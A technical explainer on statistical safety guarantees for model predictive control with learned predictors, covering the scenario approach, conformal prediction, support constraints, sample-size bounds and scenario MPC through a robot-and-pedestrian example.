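# Scenario and Conformal Guarantees for Control with Learned Predictors

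## What does it mean to keep a learned controller's failure probability below a target?

Many robots, vehicles and industrial plants run under controllers that use forecasts to plan ahead. When engineers cannot derive a forecast from physics, they fit a model to data. This learned predictor, often a neural network, forecasts either the system's own next states (how a drone will respond to a gust) or the motion of others around it (where a pedestrian will be in two seconds). The size of its errors is not known in advance, and they may cause a plan that looks safe to fail. Two statistical methods, the scenario approach and conformal prediction, use samples to bound the probability of such a failure. Neither assumes that the errors follow a particular distribution, such as a Gaussian.

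The controller is usually a form of model predictive control (MPC). At every time step, MPC solves an optimisation problem over a finite number of future steps, applies only the first control input, then moves the window forward one step and repeats. Campi, Garatti and Prandini (2019), in *Scenario Optimization for MPC*, distinguish two ways of handling disturbances. Robust MPC plans against the worst disturbance that can occur, which makes control cautious. Stochastic MPC accepts a small probability of violating a constraint in exchange for better performance. That is sensible for a power line that briefly exceeds its load limit, but they concede that it may be unacceptable where a violation wrecks the equipment.

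The running example is a robot that must pass a pedestrian. The manoeuvre lasts T = 20 time steps, and the run fails if the robot comes within half a metre of the pedestrian at any step. A neural network forecasts the pedestrian's next positions from the positions so far. The target failure probability for the run is α = 5%, and the engineers have N = 2,000 recorded pedestrian trajectories that were not used to train the network. The half metre is illustrative. The other numbers come from a simulation in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2023), which had three pedestrians and ran at eight steps a second. The example uses one pedestrian for simplicity.

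At each step the robot measures where the pedestrian is, the network forecasts the pedestrian's next positions, and the optimiser looks for inputs that keep the robot at least half a metre plus some margin from each forecast position. Without the margin, a small forecast error in the wrong direction is enough to cause a failure, but a very large margin may leave no path, in which case the robot stands still. Most of the work is in choosing the margin and knowing what it guarantees.

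### One step or the whole run

A chance constraint requires a safety condition to hold with probability at least 1 − α. The definition doesn't specify which condition. A stepwise constraint limits the probability of failure at each time step separately, while a joint constraint limits the probability of any failure during the whole run.

Suppose the robot's stepwise constraint allows a 5% probability of failure, and the robot fails with exactly that probability at each of its 20 steps. If failures at different steps were independent, the probability of at least one failure in a run would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If all the failures fell in the same runs, it would be 5%. If no two failures fell in the same run, every run would contain one, so it would be 100%. The stepwise constraint alone therefore doesn't determine the probability that a run fails, which here could be anywhere from 5%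 to 100%.

Per-step limits can still guarantee a limit for the whole run. By Boole's inequality, the probability of at least one of several events is no larger than the sum of their probabilities, so a limit of 0.25% at each of the 20 steps guarantees 5% for the run, however the steps depend on each other. Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, point out that the per-step limit shrinks as the task gets longer (for 1,000 steps it would be 0.005%), until the chance constraint is close to an absolute prohibition. Much of that caution is unnecessary because failures cluster in time. For example, a pedestrian who has strayed far from the forecast at step 7 is probably still far from it at step 8.

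*Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) lists three uses of "joint chance constraint" in the literature: several conditions at one time step, all conditions over the whole mission, and all conditions within the controller's planning window, which is typically shorter than the mission. A controller that plans five steps ahead and limits the risk within each plan to 5% does not guarantee a risk of at most 5% over a 20-step run. *Model Predictive Control with High-Probability Safety Guarantee for Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a related problem with a common formulation, which constrains single points of the predicted trajectory and so gives no guarantee for the actual trajectory as a whole. In the robot and pedestrian example, "joint" means all 20 steps of the actual run.

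When a controller replans, its optimisation problem may have a solution at step 6 and none at step 7, because the pedestrian has moved to a spot from which no permitted input keeps the required distance. Recursive feasibility means that if the planning problem has a solution now, it will have one at every later step. Robust MPC can guarantee this when the disturbances have a known bound. Without one, as Wang and Gros note, it typically holds only with some probability. The safety theorem for the replanning controller of Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues assumes feasibility at every step, so its 5% bound does not apply to a controller whose planning problem may have no solution at some step.

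A joint guarantee also covers only the probability of safety as computed at the start of the run. If the pedestrian makes an unlucky turn halfway through, the probability of finishing safely may be well under 95% even though the controller met its constraint. Wang and Gros prove that, if the controller keeps to its original policy, this remaining probability stays at or above the original level when averaged over the runs that are still safe, though it can be far lower in individual runs.

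### Why the network's own confidence is not enough

Many predictors already output an estimate of their uncertainty. A typical pedestrian predictor outputs a Gaussian distribution for each future position, with the mean as the forecast and the covariance defining ellipses around it. A robot could use this estimate by avoiding the ellipse that contains 99% of the probability.

A pedestrian may leave a predictor's 99% ellipse far more than 1% of the time. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) measures how often the true position fell inside the ellipses of Social-LSTM, a network that forecasts pedestrian motion in crowds. The 99% ellipse contained the true position about 89% of the time on average across four real-world scenes, and about 82% in the worst scene. Training and test data came from the same scenes, so unfamiliar surroundings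 do not explain the gap. The innermost ellipse, with a nominal 39%, contained about 54% of the outcomes. The predicted distribution was therefore too spread out near its center, yet it gave too little probability to positions far from the center, which are the ones that lead to collisions.

They attribute much of the problem to the usual training objective, the negative log-likelihood, which a network can reduce by improving its mean forecast without learning a meaningful covariance. Their alternative objective raised the 99% ellipse's average coverage to about 94%, which still leaves about six times the nominal number of misses. In 44 test runs in one scene, a planner's collisions fell from about nine to four with one network architecture and rose from about four to seven with another. Counts this small are weak evidence, though across all the scenes and architectures the planner did better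 where calibration had improved substantially. A 2025 review, *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, reports more generally that motion predictors often overestimate uncertainty in familiar scenes and underestimate it in novel or interactive ones. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) notes that overconfident models can lead to collisions under plans that looked safe, while underconfident ones may keep a robot from making progress.

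A second shortcut is to ignore the network's confidence, measure the spread of its past errors and assume that they are Gaussian. This can underestimate the probability of large errors. For the robot's budget of 0.25% per step, the Gaussian margin is about 2.8 standard deviations. The Cantelli inequality, which uses only the mean and variance, gives a worst-case margin of about 20. Because the engineers do not know the shape of the distribution, the margin they need could be up to about seven times the Gaussian one.

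In *Stochastic MPC under Heavy-Tailed Disturbances*, Ye and Tang (2026) simulated what happens when the Gaussian assumption is wrong. They subjected a chemical process and a wheeled robot to disturbances from a Student-t distribution, which produces extreme values much more often than a Gaussian. Compared with a Gaussian margin, a margin fitted to the actual tail cut the rate of constraint violations about sixfold for the process and tenfold for the robot. Because they chose the heavy tails, the result shows how much a wrong assumption can raise the violation rate, but not how often real prediction errors have heavy tails. They also show that, in a linear system, a stabilising feedback controller can shrink the scale of the extremes but cannot turn a heavy tail into a light one.

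### What "distribution-free" covers

A distribution-free guarantee holds whatever the distribution of the data. The bound on the failure probability is valid even if the pedestrian's deviations from the forecast are skewed, have heavy tails, or have two peaks because people go left or right. It is also valid if the network is bad, but the margins are then large and the robot is slow.

The guarantee requires the data to come from the distribution that the controller will meet in operation. A guarantee computed from recordings of a quiet campus path does not cover a robot at a railway station, and one computed from simulator data holds only in the simulator. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) note in their survey, *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, that reality will always differ from simulation. The robot's own behaviour can also change the distribution. Lindemann,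 Cleaveland and colleagues assume that the robot's motion does not affect how pedestrians walk. They consider this approximately true of a cautious car and acknowledge that it may fail when a robot gets too close to someone.

The condition is usually stated as the data being independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that every item comes from the same distribution and no item carries information about another. Each item here is a whole trajectory, so the condition still allows each position within a trajectory to depend on the one before. The trajectories of two thousand people filmed on separate occasions at the same crossing would come close to meeting it.

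Conformal prediction needs only exchangeable data, a slightly weaker requirement than i.i.d. data. Data are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. For example, 2,001 walks drawn at random without replacement from an archive of 5,000 are exchangeable because every order is equally likely, but they are not independent because no walk can be drawn twice. The 20 successive positions of one walker are not exchangeable, because a shuffled sequence would no longer look like a walk. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable, and they are the main case in practice.

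The 2,000 trajectories in the example form a calibration set, which is held-out data the engineers use to compute the error threshold. They have to be separate from the training data because a network's errors tend to be smaller on examples it was fitted to than on new ones. The original simulation used 2,000 trajectories for training, another 2,000 for calibration and 500 for a final test. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues consider this need for separate data a weakness of conformal methods, since real pedestrian datasets are often too small to divide, and they would rather train the network to be reliable in the first place. Their objection is reasonable for small datasets, but in their own results better training still leaves a gap of unknown size on the next dataset, and measuring that gap requires some held-out data.

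Since the calibration set is a random sample, "a failure probability of 5%" can mean two things. A marginal guarantee bounds the failure probability averaged over random draws of both the calibration data and the new case. If a thousand teams each recorded their own 2,000 pedestrians, computed their own margin and made one run, the expected number of failures would be at most 50. A calibration-conditional guarantee bounds the failure probability for the calibration set actually drawn, with confidence 1 − β. With β = 0.001, on average at most one of the thousand teams would get a margin whose failure probability exceeds 5%.

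The distinction matters to a manufacturer that calibrates once and installs the same margin in every robot it sells. Lindemann and colleagues' survey gives the distribution of the failure probability across calibration sets, for errors that vary continuously. With 2,000 trajectories and a single error threshold calibrated to a 5% target, the failure probability is usually within one percentage point of the target, but it is slightly higher than the target for nearly half of all calibration sets. The marginal guarantee permits this because it limits only the average over calibration sets.

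A method that assumes nothing about the distribution still has no information about events missing from its data. Among 2,000 trajectories, we should expect about five to exceed the robot's 0.25% threshold at any given step and none to show a one-in-a-million lurch. Ye and Tang make this criticism of both scenario and conformal methods, and it is fair for very small target failure probabilities. They add that scenario sampling may break down altogether for distributions so heavy-tailed that they have no mean. That concern applies to averages of the disturbance itself, but the guarantees here count failures, where each outcome is a zero or a one, and Campi and colleagues state the scenario bound for every distribution.

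### Two ways to use the samples

The scenario approach goes back to papers by Giuseppe Calafiore and Marco Campi in 2005 and 2006 on designing controllers for uncertain systems. A scenario is one sampled case of the uncertainty, here one possible path of the pedestrian. The designer collects N scenarios and uses an optimiser to find the best decision that satisfies the safety condition in all of them, so the robot's plan keeps its distance from all 2,000 paths. Given the number of scenarios and decision variables, the theory bounds the probability that this plan fails on a new path, with confidence 1 − β. The classical results concern convex problems, in which any blend of two acceptable decisions is also acceptable. Passing a pedestrian is not convex, because the robot can go left or right but not through the middle. Extensions to such problems are more recent.

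Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer developed conformal prediction for statistics and machine learning, not for control, and set it out in a 2005 book. The method gives each calibration trajectory a nonconformity score, which measures how badly the forecast missed, for example by the distance between forecast and actual position. Sorting the 2,000 scores gives a threshold that the next score will exceed with at most the chosen probability, and the robot adds that threshold to its half metre. In the basic form the guarantee is marginal, and a slightly larger threshold makes it calibration-conditional. Calafiore (2026), in *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization*, traces both methods to exchangeability. A new case can cause a failure only if it would have been one of the few that fix the plan or the threshold, or one of those deliberately left out, and exchangeability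 makes it no more likely to be one of these than any sampled case.

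## How does the scenario approach turn sampled cases into a bound on failure?

Let x be the robot's plan, a list of two inputs for each of the 20 time steps, and let δ be one path that the pedestrian might take. X(δ) is the set of plans that are safe if the pedestrian takes that path. The engineers want the cheapest plan, for example the one that reaches the goal with the least effort, among those that fail on at most a fraction α of paths. This is the chance-constrained problem:

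minimise c(x), subject to P{x ∈ X(δ)} ≥ 1 − α,

where c(x) is the cost of the plan and P is the distribution of the pedestrian's paths.

The engineers do not know P, and the problem would be hard even if they did. *Decision-Scaled Scenario Approach for Rare Chance-Constrained Optimization* (Choi, Deo and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking a single plan means computing an integral over many dimensions. The plans that meet the constraint also typically form a non-convex set, even when each X(δ) is convex, so an optimiser can stop at a poor plan with no sign that a better one exists.

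The scenario program replaces the probability with N recorded paths δ₁, …, δ_N:

minimise c(x), subject to x ∈ X(δ₁), x ∈ X(δ₂), …, x ∈ X(δ_N).

The solution x* is safe against every recorded path, but it could still fail on a new one. The probability that it does is its violation probability, V(x*). The engineers cannot compute V(x*), and a different set of 2,000 recordings would have produced a different plan with its own violation probability. The theory bounds V(x*) for every possible P.

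### Making the robot's problem convex

The classical theory requires every X(δ) to be convex. The engineers can arrange this by deciding in advance that the robot will pass on the left. For each recorded path and time step, they draw a line half a metre to the left of the pedestrian and require the robot to stay to the left of it. This is stricter than requiring the robot to stay half a metre away, so any plan that satisfies it also keeps that distance, though the robot may give the pedestrian more room than necessary.

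The permitted positions at each step now form a half-plane. If the robot's position depends linearly on its inputs, each half-plane becomes one linear inequality in the 40 inputs, and the problem is convex with d = 40 variables. Each recording contributes 20 inequalities but counts as one scenario, because the plan fails on that path if it violates any of them. The bound therefore covers the whole run.

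The engineers can also build scenarios from the learned predictor's errors instead of raw paths. They store the network's 20 forecast errors for each recorded walk and add each sequence of errors to the current forecast, which gives 2,000 possible futures for this pedestrian.

### Why only a few scenarios determine the plan

Most of the 2,000 paths do not affect x*. For example, if a pedestrian kept well to the right and the robot passes on the left, deleting that recording would leave the plan unchanged. A support constraint is a scenario whose removal would change the solution. A convex problem with d variables has at most d support constraints, however large N is.

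This follows from a theorem of Eduard Helly: if finitely many convex sets in d dimensions have no point in common, then some d + 1 of them have no point in common. The N sets X(δ₁), …, X(δ_N) and the set of permitted plans with a lower objective value than x* have no common point, because x* has the lowest objective value of any permitted plan that is safe against every recording. So some d + 1 of these N + 1 sets have no common point. That group must include the set of better plans, since all the other sets contain x*. This leaves at most d recordings that together rule out every better plan, so deleting all the other recordings would not change x*. For the robot, at most 40 of the 2,000 recordings determine the plan.

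To bound the average failure probability, suppose the engineers had recorded one more walk. If the plan made from the first N walks fails on the extra one, adding that walk would change the plan, so it is a support constraint of the program with all N + 1. At most d of the N + 1 walks are support constraints, and because the walks are independent draws, each is equally likely to be the extra one. The average failure probability is therefore at most d/(N + 1), which for the robot is 40/2,001, or 2.0%.

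That figure is a marginal guarantee. The scenario approach also gives a calibration-conditional one.

### The binomial-tail theorem

Calafiore and Campi (2005), in *Uncertain Convex Programs*, gave an early explicit bound of this kind. In 2008 Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved one that nobody can improve without further assumptions:

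Pᴺ{V(x*) > α} ≤ Σ C(N,i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, d − 1.

Here Pᴺ is the probability over the draw of the N scenarios, and C(N,i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the probability of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability α. Setting it equal to β gives a calibration-conditional guarantee that, with confidence 1 − β, the plan fails on at most a fraction α of fresh paths.

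The case d = 1 can be checked by hand. Suppose the only decision is a safety margin, and the program picks the smallest margin that covers all N recorded errors, which is the largest error. That margin is exceeded more than a fraction α of the time only if all N errors fell outside the worst α fraction of the distribution, which happens with probability (1 − α)ᴺ. The sum above gives the same value, because only its i = 0 term remains when d = 1.

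For larger d, Campi and Garatti begin with fully supported problems, in which exactly d scenarios are support constraints with probability one. The proof is a counting argument.

If we draw m scenarios, with m at least d, any of the C(m,d) subsets of size d could be the support constraints. The draws are independent and identically distributed, so each subset has probability 1/C(m,d) of being the one.

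The first d scenarios are the support constraints exactly when the plan computed from them alone is safe on the other m − d. If that plan has violation probability v, it is safe on all the others with probability (1 − v)ᵐ⁻ᵈ. Averaged over the possible values of v, this probability must equal 1/C(m,d), the probability that the first d scenarios are the support constraints.

This equation holds for every m ≥ d, which fixes all the moments of the distribution of V. On a bounded interval the moments determine the distribution, and the only one with these moments is P{V ≤ v} = vᵈ. So the violation probability of a plan computed from just d scenarios has this distribution in every fully supported problem, whatever the cost, the constraints or P.

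With N scenarios, the probability that the plan's violation probability exceeds α is the number of possible support sets, C(N,d), times the probability that a given set supports the plan and the plan's violation probability exceeds α. Integrating by parts d − 1 times shows that this product equals the binomial sum.

Most problems are not fully supported. In those cases, Campi and Garatti inflate a ball around x* until it touches the boundaries of d constraints. The same counting argument applies to the ball, and the ball violates at least as many constraints as x* does, so the sum becomes an upper bound for x*. When constraints coincide and even the ball has fewer than d supports, they shift each constraint by a small random amount, apply the result, and let the shift go to zero.

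Two of their examples show the difference between an exact probability and an upper bound. The first is the strip of smallest vertical width that contains 1,650 points drawn in the plane from any distribution with a density. The strip has three variables and is fully supported, so the probability that it misses more than 1% of the distribution is exactly the binomial sum, about 10⁻⁵. The second is the smallest disk containing the points. It also has three variables, but 10⁻⁵ is only an upper bound, because two far-apart points can be enough to determine the disk. An earlier bound gives 48.4 for the same numbers, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

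### How many recordings the robot needs

The binomial sum does not solve neatly for N. Campi and colleagues give a simpler condition that is enough to satisfy it:

N ≥ (2/α)(ln(1/β) + d).

With α = 0.05, β = 10⁻⁶ and d = 40, this comes to 40 × (13.8 + 40), or 2,153 scenarios, which is more than the 2,000 the engineers have. The formula is sufficient but not necessary, and solving the binomial sum numerically gives 1,532 scenarios for the same α and β. The sum is the better choice when data are limited. With all 2,000 scenarios, it lets the engineers certify a bound of just under 3.9% on the failure probability, compared with 5.4% from the explicit formula.

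Higher confidence requires few extra scenarios because β appears only inside a logarithm. In the explicit formula, reducing β from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁹ adds 276 scenarios, whereas doubling the number of variables from 40 to 80 adds 1,600. Scenario papers therefore often choose a β small enough to ignore, and designers look for plans with fewer free parameters.

### Discarding scenarios

The plan has to clear all 2,000 recorded paths. If one recorded pedestrian suddenly swerved left, every robot will make a wide detour because of that one person. In sampling and discarding, the designer removes k scenarios and optimises against the rest. Campi and colleagues state the bound for this case:

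Pᴺ{V(x*) > α} ≤ C(k + d − 1, k) × Σ C(N,i) αⁱ (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed over i = 0, …, k + d − 1.

The designer may use any rule to choose which scenarios to drop, as long as the final plan violates every dropped scenario. Campi and colleagues describe a greedy rule that tries removing each active constraint (one that the current plan only just satisfies), solving the program again each time, and keeps the removal that lowers the cost most. It repeats this until the plan violates k scenarios.

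The factor C(k + d − 1, k) accounts for the freedom to choose which recordings to drop, and it loosens the bound considerably. If the engineers drop 40 of their 2,000 recordings, the plan fails on 2% of the data, but the bound on its failure probability rises from 3.9% to about 10.9%. They would need many more recordings to get back to 5%. As N grows with k/N held fixed, the bound approaches k/N, so a designer with plenty of data can come close to the best plan that the original chance constraint allows.

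Later work removes the factor but requires a more rigid procedure, in which the designer can't choose which scenarios to discard. In the version that O'Sullivan, Romao and Margellos (2025) restate, the designer solves the program, discards all d of its support constraints, solves again, and continues in batches of d. For fully supported problems, the bound is then the plain binomial sum up to k + d − 1. If the robot's problem were fully supported, discarding one batch of 40 would give a bound of about 6.4%.

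Another option is to let the optimiser decide which scenarios' constraints to violate. *Scen-Opt* (Wooding, Garatti and colleagues, 2026), a software toolbox for scenario programs, includes a version in which the plan may violate any scenario's constraint but incurs a penalty proportional to the violation. If the set of plans is bounded, a solution then always exists, even when no single plan satisfies the constraints from all the recordings. Each violated scenario counts as a support constraint in the risk calculation, so violations still raise the bound.

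### Judging the plan after solving

The number of support constraints is often far below d. A plan with 40 inputs might touch only a handful of recorded paths, and a bound based on d = 40 then overstates the risk. Campi and Garatti (2016), in *Wait-and-judge scenario optimization*, make the bound depend on the number k of support constraints observed after solving. Their bound is ε(k) = 1 − t, where t is the solution between 0 and 1 of

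(β/(N + 1)) × Σ C(m,k) tᵐ⁻ᵏ = C(N,k) tᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over m = k, …, N.

With confidence 1 − β, the violation probability is at most ε(k) for whatever k turns up.

They tested this on 1,000 points drawn from a Gaussian in 100 dimensions, fitting the smallest sphere that contained them all. The problem has 101 variables, and with β = 10⁻⁶ the 2008 theorem limits the probability that a new point falls outside the sphere to 15.17%. The solution had only 28 support constraints, which lowered the bound to 6.71%. The true probability was 3.67%, which they could compute because they had chosen the distribution. Over 500 repetitions the number of support constraints ranged from 20 to 43, and the bound held every time. On average the true probability was 44% of the bound.

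It would be wrong to replace d with k in the 2008 theorem. For the sphere, that would give 5.97%, which is valid for a problem known in advance to have 28 support constraints but not for one that could have had up to 101. The gap between 5.97% and 6.71% is small, and it is the main drawback of counting the support constraints only after solving. If k turns out to be close to d, the new bound is slightly worse than the old one. To count the support constraints, the designer must also solve the program again for each active constraint, leaving that constraint out, and cannot tell beforehand how many scenarios will be enough.

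The 2016 theorem also assumes non-degeneracy, meaning that the support constraints alone reproduce the solution. A scenario that appears twice in the data can break this assumption, because removing either copy leaves the solution unchanged. Wooding and colleagues use a newer form of the bound that does not need this assumption. It uses the size of the smallest set of scenarios that reproduces the solution, which they call the complexity.

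The confidence 1 − β covers the whole procedure of drawing data, solving, counting and reading off the bound. It does not guarantee that among runs with, for example, six support constraints, the failure probability exceeds the bound in at most a fraction β of them. Garatti and Campi prove in *On Conditional Risk Assessments in Scenario Optimization* that the data alone cannot give such a conditional guarantee, though a mild prior assumption about the complexity is enough to obtain one.

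### When the problem is not convex

The robot could choose its side by solving two convex programs, one for passing on the left and one for the right, and using the plan with the lower objective value. Each program has a probability β of misleading data, so the chosen plan meets the bound with confidence at least 1 − 2β. With ten pedestrians, there would be 1,024 combinations of sides, and the guaranteed confidence would fall to 1 − 1,024β. Under the explicit formula, restoring the original confidence takes only 277 more scenarios, but solving 1,024 programs in time would be difficult.

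This technique fails when the plan passes through a neural network that models the robot's own dynamics, because the safe set may then have any shape. The limit of d support constraints also no longer holds. Suppose the right-hand route is better but two recorded paths each block it. Removing either recording leaves the route blocked, so neither is a support constraint, yet removing both would change the plan. Counting support constraints can therefore miss scenarios that affect the plan.

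Campi, Garatti and Federico Ramponi extended the theory to such problems in 2018. In their version, k is the size of a set of scenarios from which the same algorithm, given nothing else, would produce the same plan. The argument is a union bound. Fix k of the N scenarios. They determine a plan, and if that plan has violation probability above ε, it passes the other N − k with probability less than (1 − ε)ᴺ⁻ᵏ. There are C(N,k) ways to choose the k scenarios, and k can be anything from 0 to N − 1. Sharing β equally among those N values of k gives

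ε(k) = 1 − [β / (N × C(N,k))]^(1/(N − k)).

The argument needs a fixed rule that turns recordings into a plan, and the plan must be safe on all of them. It does not need convexity or an optimal plan, so a solver that stops at a local optimum is acceptable. For the robot, with N = 2,000 and β = 10⁻⁶, the two after-the-fact bounds compare as follows.

| Scenarios that determine the plan | Bound for a convex problem | Bound for a non-convex problem |
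|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| 20 | 2.8% | 6.4% |
| 40 | 4.3% | 10.4% |

The non-convex bound is about two to two and a half times as large as the convex one. k is also not guaranteed to be small, so the engineers may find only after solving the problem that they can certify almost nothing. *Scenario optimization with constraint relaxation in a non-convex setup* (Garatti and Campi, 2023) extends the penalty version to non-convex problems.

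Finding the smallest set of scenarios that reproduces the plan can be the bottleneck. *Online Complexity Estimation for Repetitive Scenario Design* (Berger and Jungers, 2025) describes the effort as typically exponential in N. A designer can instead delete scenarios one at a time, restoring any whose deletion changes the plan. This requires solving the problem about N more times and gives a valid bound, though possibly a looser one than the smallest set would.

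An older alternative to assuming convexity is to use the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how many different patterns of safe and unsafe cases a family of decisions can produce. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, use both this dimension and the scenario approach to certify systems known only through samples. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis version covers more kinds of certificate but typically needs more samples than the scenario version, which requires the certificate to be convex in its unknown parameters.

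### What the scenarios have to satisfy

All these bounds assume that the scenarios are drawn independently from the distribution the robot will meet. Two thousand recordings of 200 people, filmed ten times each, are not independent, because the ten walks of one person resemble each other. The recordings may therefore contain much less information than the 2,000 independent samples the formula assumes.

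Adding stored forecast errors to the current forecast also requires that the errors have the same distribution now as when the engineers recorded them. If the network errs more when people turn, errors pooled from all the walks will understate the risk for a pedestrian who is turning. As with any calibration set, the walks must be held out from training.

The program must have a single solution, so that the data determine the plan. If several plans tie for the lowest cost, a fixed rule picks one, for example the plan with the smallest norm, and Campi and Garatti show that the 2008 theorem holds unchanged. Some samples may leave the program with no solution, and so no plan to certify. Their bound then limits the probability that a solution exists and violates the constraint too often.

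If the engineers tune the problem on the same recordings, the bound has to account for it. Trying several safe distances or cost functions and keeping the one that gives the best plan also uses the data to choose. A union bound, as for the two sides, can cover a short list of options fixed in advance.

### Rare failures

The required number of scenarios grows in proportion to 1/α, because an event with probability α occurs about once in every 1/α draws. For d = 10 and β = 10⁻⁵, Campi and Garatti calculate that 581 scenarios are needed for a 5% failure probability and 29,513 for 0.1%. The explicit formula gives about 108,000 recordings for the robot at a target of 0.1%.

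Choi and colleagues give the example of a single variable at 0.1% risk and 95% confidence, for which the explicit formula requires 7,992 constraints. The formula is conservative, since the exact condition (1 − α)ᴺ ≤ β requires only 2,995. But the exact number also grows with 1/α, and the optimiser must handle every scenario as a constraint, which is a serious problem for a controller with little time and modest hardware.

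Their remedy is to scale the decision variables inside each constraint, so that a plan has to satisfy a harsher version of every sampled case. Roughly, ordinary errors are then used in place of rare ones. The number of samples grows as (1/α)^(1/sᵃ) instead of 1/α, where s > 1 is the scaling factor and a is a tail index for how fast the probability of large disturbances falls. For a Gaussian, a is 2. With s = 1.5 and α = 0.1%, the growth factor falls from 1,000 to about 22, ignoring constants.

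The saving comes from assumptions about the tail of the disturbance distribution. The logarithm of the density has to fall off like a power of the distance from the origin, which includes Gaussian, exponential and Weibull distributions but excludes the Student-t disturbances that Ye and Tang simulated. The constraint must also behave regularly when both decision and disturbance are large. Even then, the guarantee is asymptotic. It holds once α is small enough, but it doesn't establish whether any particular α is small enough. For a robot whose forecast errors have an unknown tail, relying on these assumptions removes much of the reason for using scenarios.

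Berger and Jungers reduce the number of samples needed by learning from earlier problems, which suits a planner that repeatedly solves similar ones. They treat the effective number of support constraints as an unknown parameter θ and model the violation probability with a Beta distribution, which is exact for fully supported problems. After each problem, they record the number of scenarios used and the solution's violation probability, refit θ by maximum likelihood, and use it to choose the next sample size. In one example, they plan a path through 100 waypoints in the plane (200 variables) using 20 sampled positions of the obstacles. The 2008 theorem gives no guarantee in this case because the number of samples N is smaller than the number of variables d.

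They prove that the method converges to the best sample size when the complexity is the same in every problem. Their evidence for problems that change over time or are not convex is experimental. The method also needs the violation probability of each solution. When this cannot be computed, estimating it takes extra samples that their analysis does not count. The method therefore helps most where sampling is easy and optimisation is slow, as with a good simulator, and much less where each scenario requires filming another pedestrian.

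## How are scenarios used in a controller that replans at every step?

The bounds in the previous section apply to a plan that the robot makes once and follows to the end. A predictive controller makes a new plan at every time step and carries out only the first step of it. Scenario MPC therefore solves a new scenario program each time. Schildbach, Fagiano and colleagues (2013), in *The Scenario Approach for Stochastic Model Predictive Control*, set out the cycle, which for the robot looks like this:

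1. Measure where the robot and the pedestrian are.
2. Draw N scenarios of how the pedestrian may move over the planning horizon, here the next five steps.
3. Find the cheapest inputs for those five steps that keep the robot clear of the pedestrian in every scenario, leaving out a few scenarios if the design allows for it.
4. Apply the inputs for the first step, then start again.

The robot will see how the pedestrian moves before it applies its second input, so a fixed list of inputs has to leave room for errors that the robot could have corrected. Campi and colleagues let each planned input depend linearly on the disturbances that will have occurred by then, which keeps the problem convex. However, the number of variables grows with the square of the horizon, and the number of scenarios needed grows with it. In their example, which has four masses connected by springs, three control forces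 and a five-step horizon, the plan has 75 variables, compared with 15 for a fixed list. With 1,500 scenarios and β = 10⁻⁶, the theorem guaranteed that the plan would respect all its limits with a probability of 92%, and simulation gave 97%. Discarding 50 scenarios reduced the objective being minimized by a fifth, but lowered the guarantee to 84.5% and the simulated probability to 93.7%.

### One certified plan, many plans in a run

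The 92% is the probability that a single plan violates no limits if carried out for all five steps. But the controller never carries out a whole plan, and the user wants to know how often the system will violate its limits during the run.

Suppose the robot's five-step plan has ten variables. By the explicit formula, 953 scenarios are enough to limit the plan's failure probability to 5% with β = 10⁻⁶. The one step the robot takes from each plan then has at most a 5% risk, but over 20 steps Boole's inequality gives a bound of 100%, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing 5% for the whole run this way requires limiting each plan to 0.25%, which takes 19,053 scenarios at every step. Much of this sampling is wasted because the guarantee also covers steps two to five of each plan, and the robot replans before it reaches them.

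Schildbach and colleagues avoid this waste. Only the first input affects the next state, so the robot's next-step constraint involves two of the ten variables, and at most two scenarios can be support constraints because of it. They call this limit the support rank, ρ, and it never exceeds the number of inputs per step, however long the horizon is. An extension of the scenario theory to several chance constraints then bounds the probability of a violation at the next step, averaged over the draw of the N scenarios, by ρ/(N + 1).

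They also change the guarantee, limiting the fraction of time steps at which a violation occurs instead of certifying every step with high confidence. The bound ρ/(N + 1) holds from any current state, so it also holds on average over the states the run might reach. Summing over the steps shows that the expected fraction of violations is at most ρ/(N + 1) for a run of any length. For an endless run, they prove that the long-run fraction is also at most the target with probability one. This holds even though successive violations may depend on each other, because the difference between whether a violation occurs at a step and its probability given the past averages out to zero.

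The test system has two states, two inputs, a randomly varying coefficient and Gaussian noise, and it may violate its limits at 10% of steps. With ρ = 2, this requires 19 scenarios, since 2/20 is 10%. Over 10,000 simulated steps, the system violated its limits 9.87% of the time. Earlier scenario controllers needed about 400 scenarios for the same problem and violated the limits about 0.05% of the time, which is far more cautious than the 10% target requires. With separate targets of 5% and 10% for the two limits, 19 and 9 scenarios gave violation rates of 5.14% and 9.94%. The 5.14% is within the error expected from 10,000 steps.

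With so few scenarios, a single outlier can make the controller behave erratically. Drawing 1,295 scenarios and discarding 100 of them lowered the average cost only from 3.78 to 3.72, but reduced its standard deviation from 0.54 to 0.42.

A limit on the average violation rate over time suits applications such as keeping a building's temperature within a comfortable range or limiting fatigue in wind turbine blades. It is less suitable when a single violation is an accident. With 19 scenarios and ρ = 2, the average violation probability is at most 10%, but in the worst case about 8% of draws of the scenarios produce an input whose violation probability is above 20%. For safety-critical tasks like these, the limit that Wang and Gros propose on the risk of the whole mission is closer to what the user wants. They implement it for linear systems with a scenario-based algorithm.

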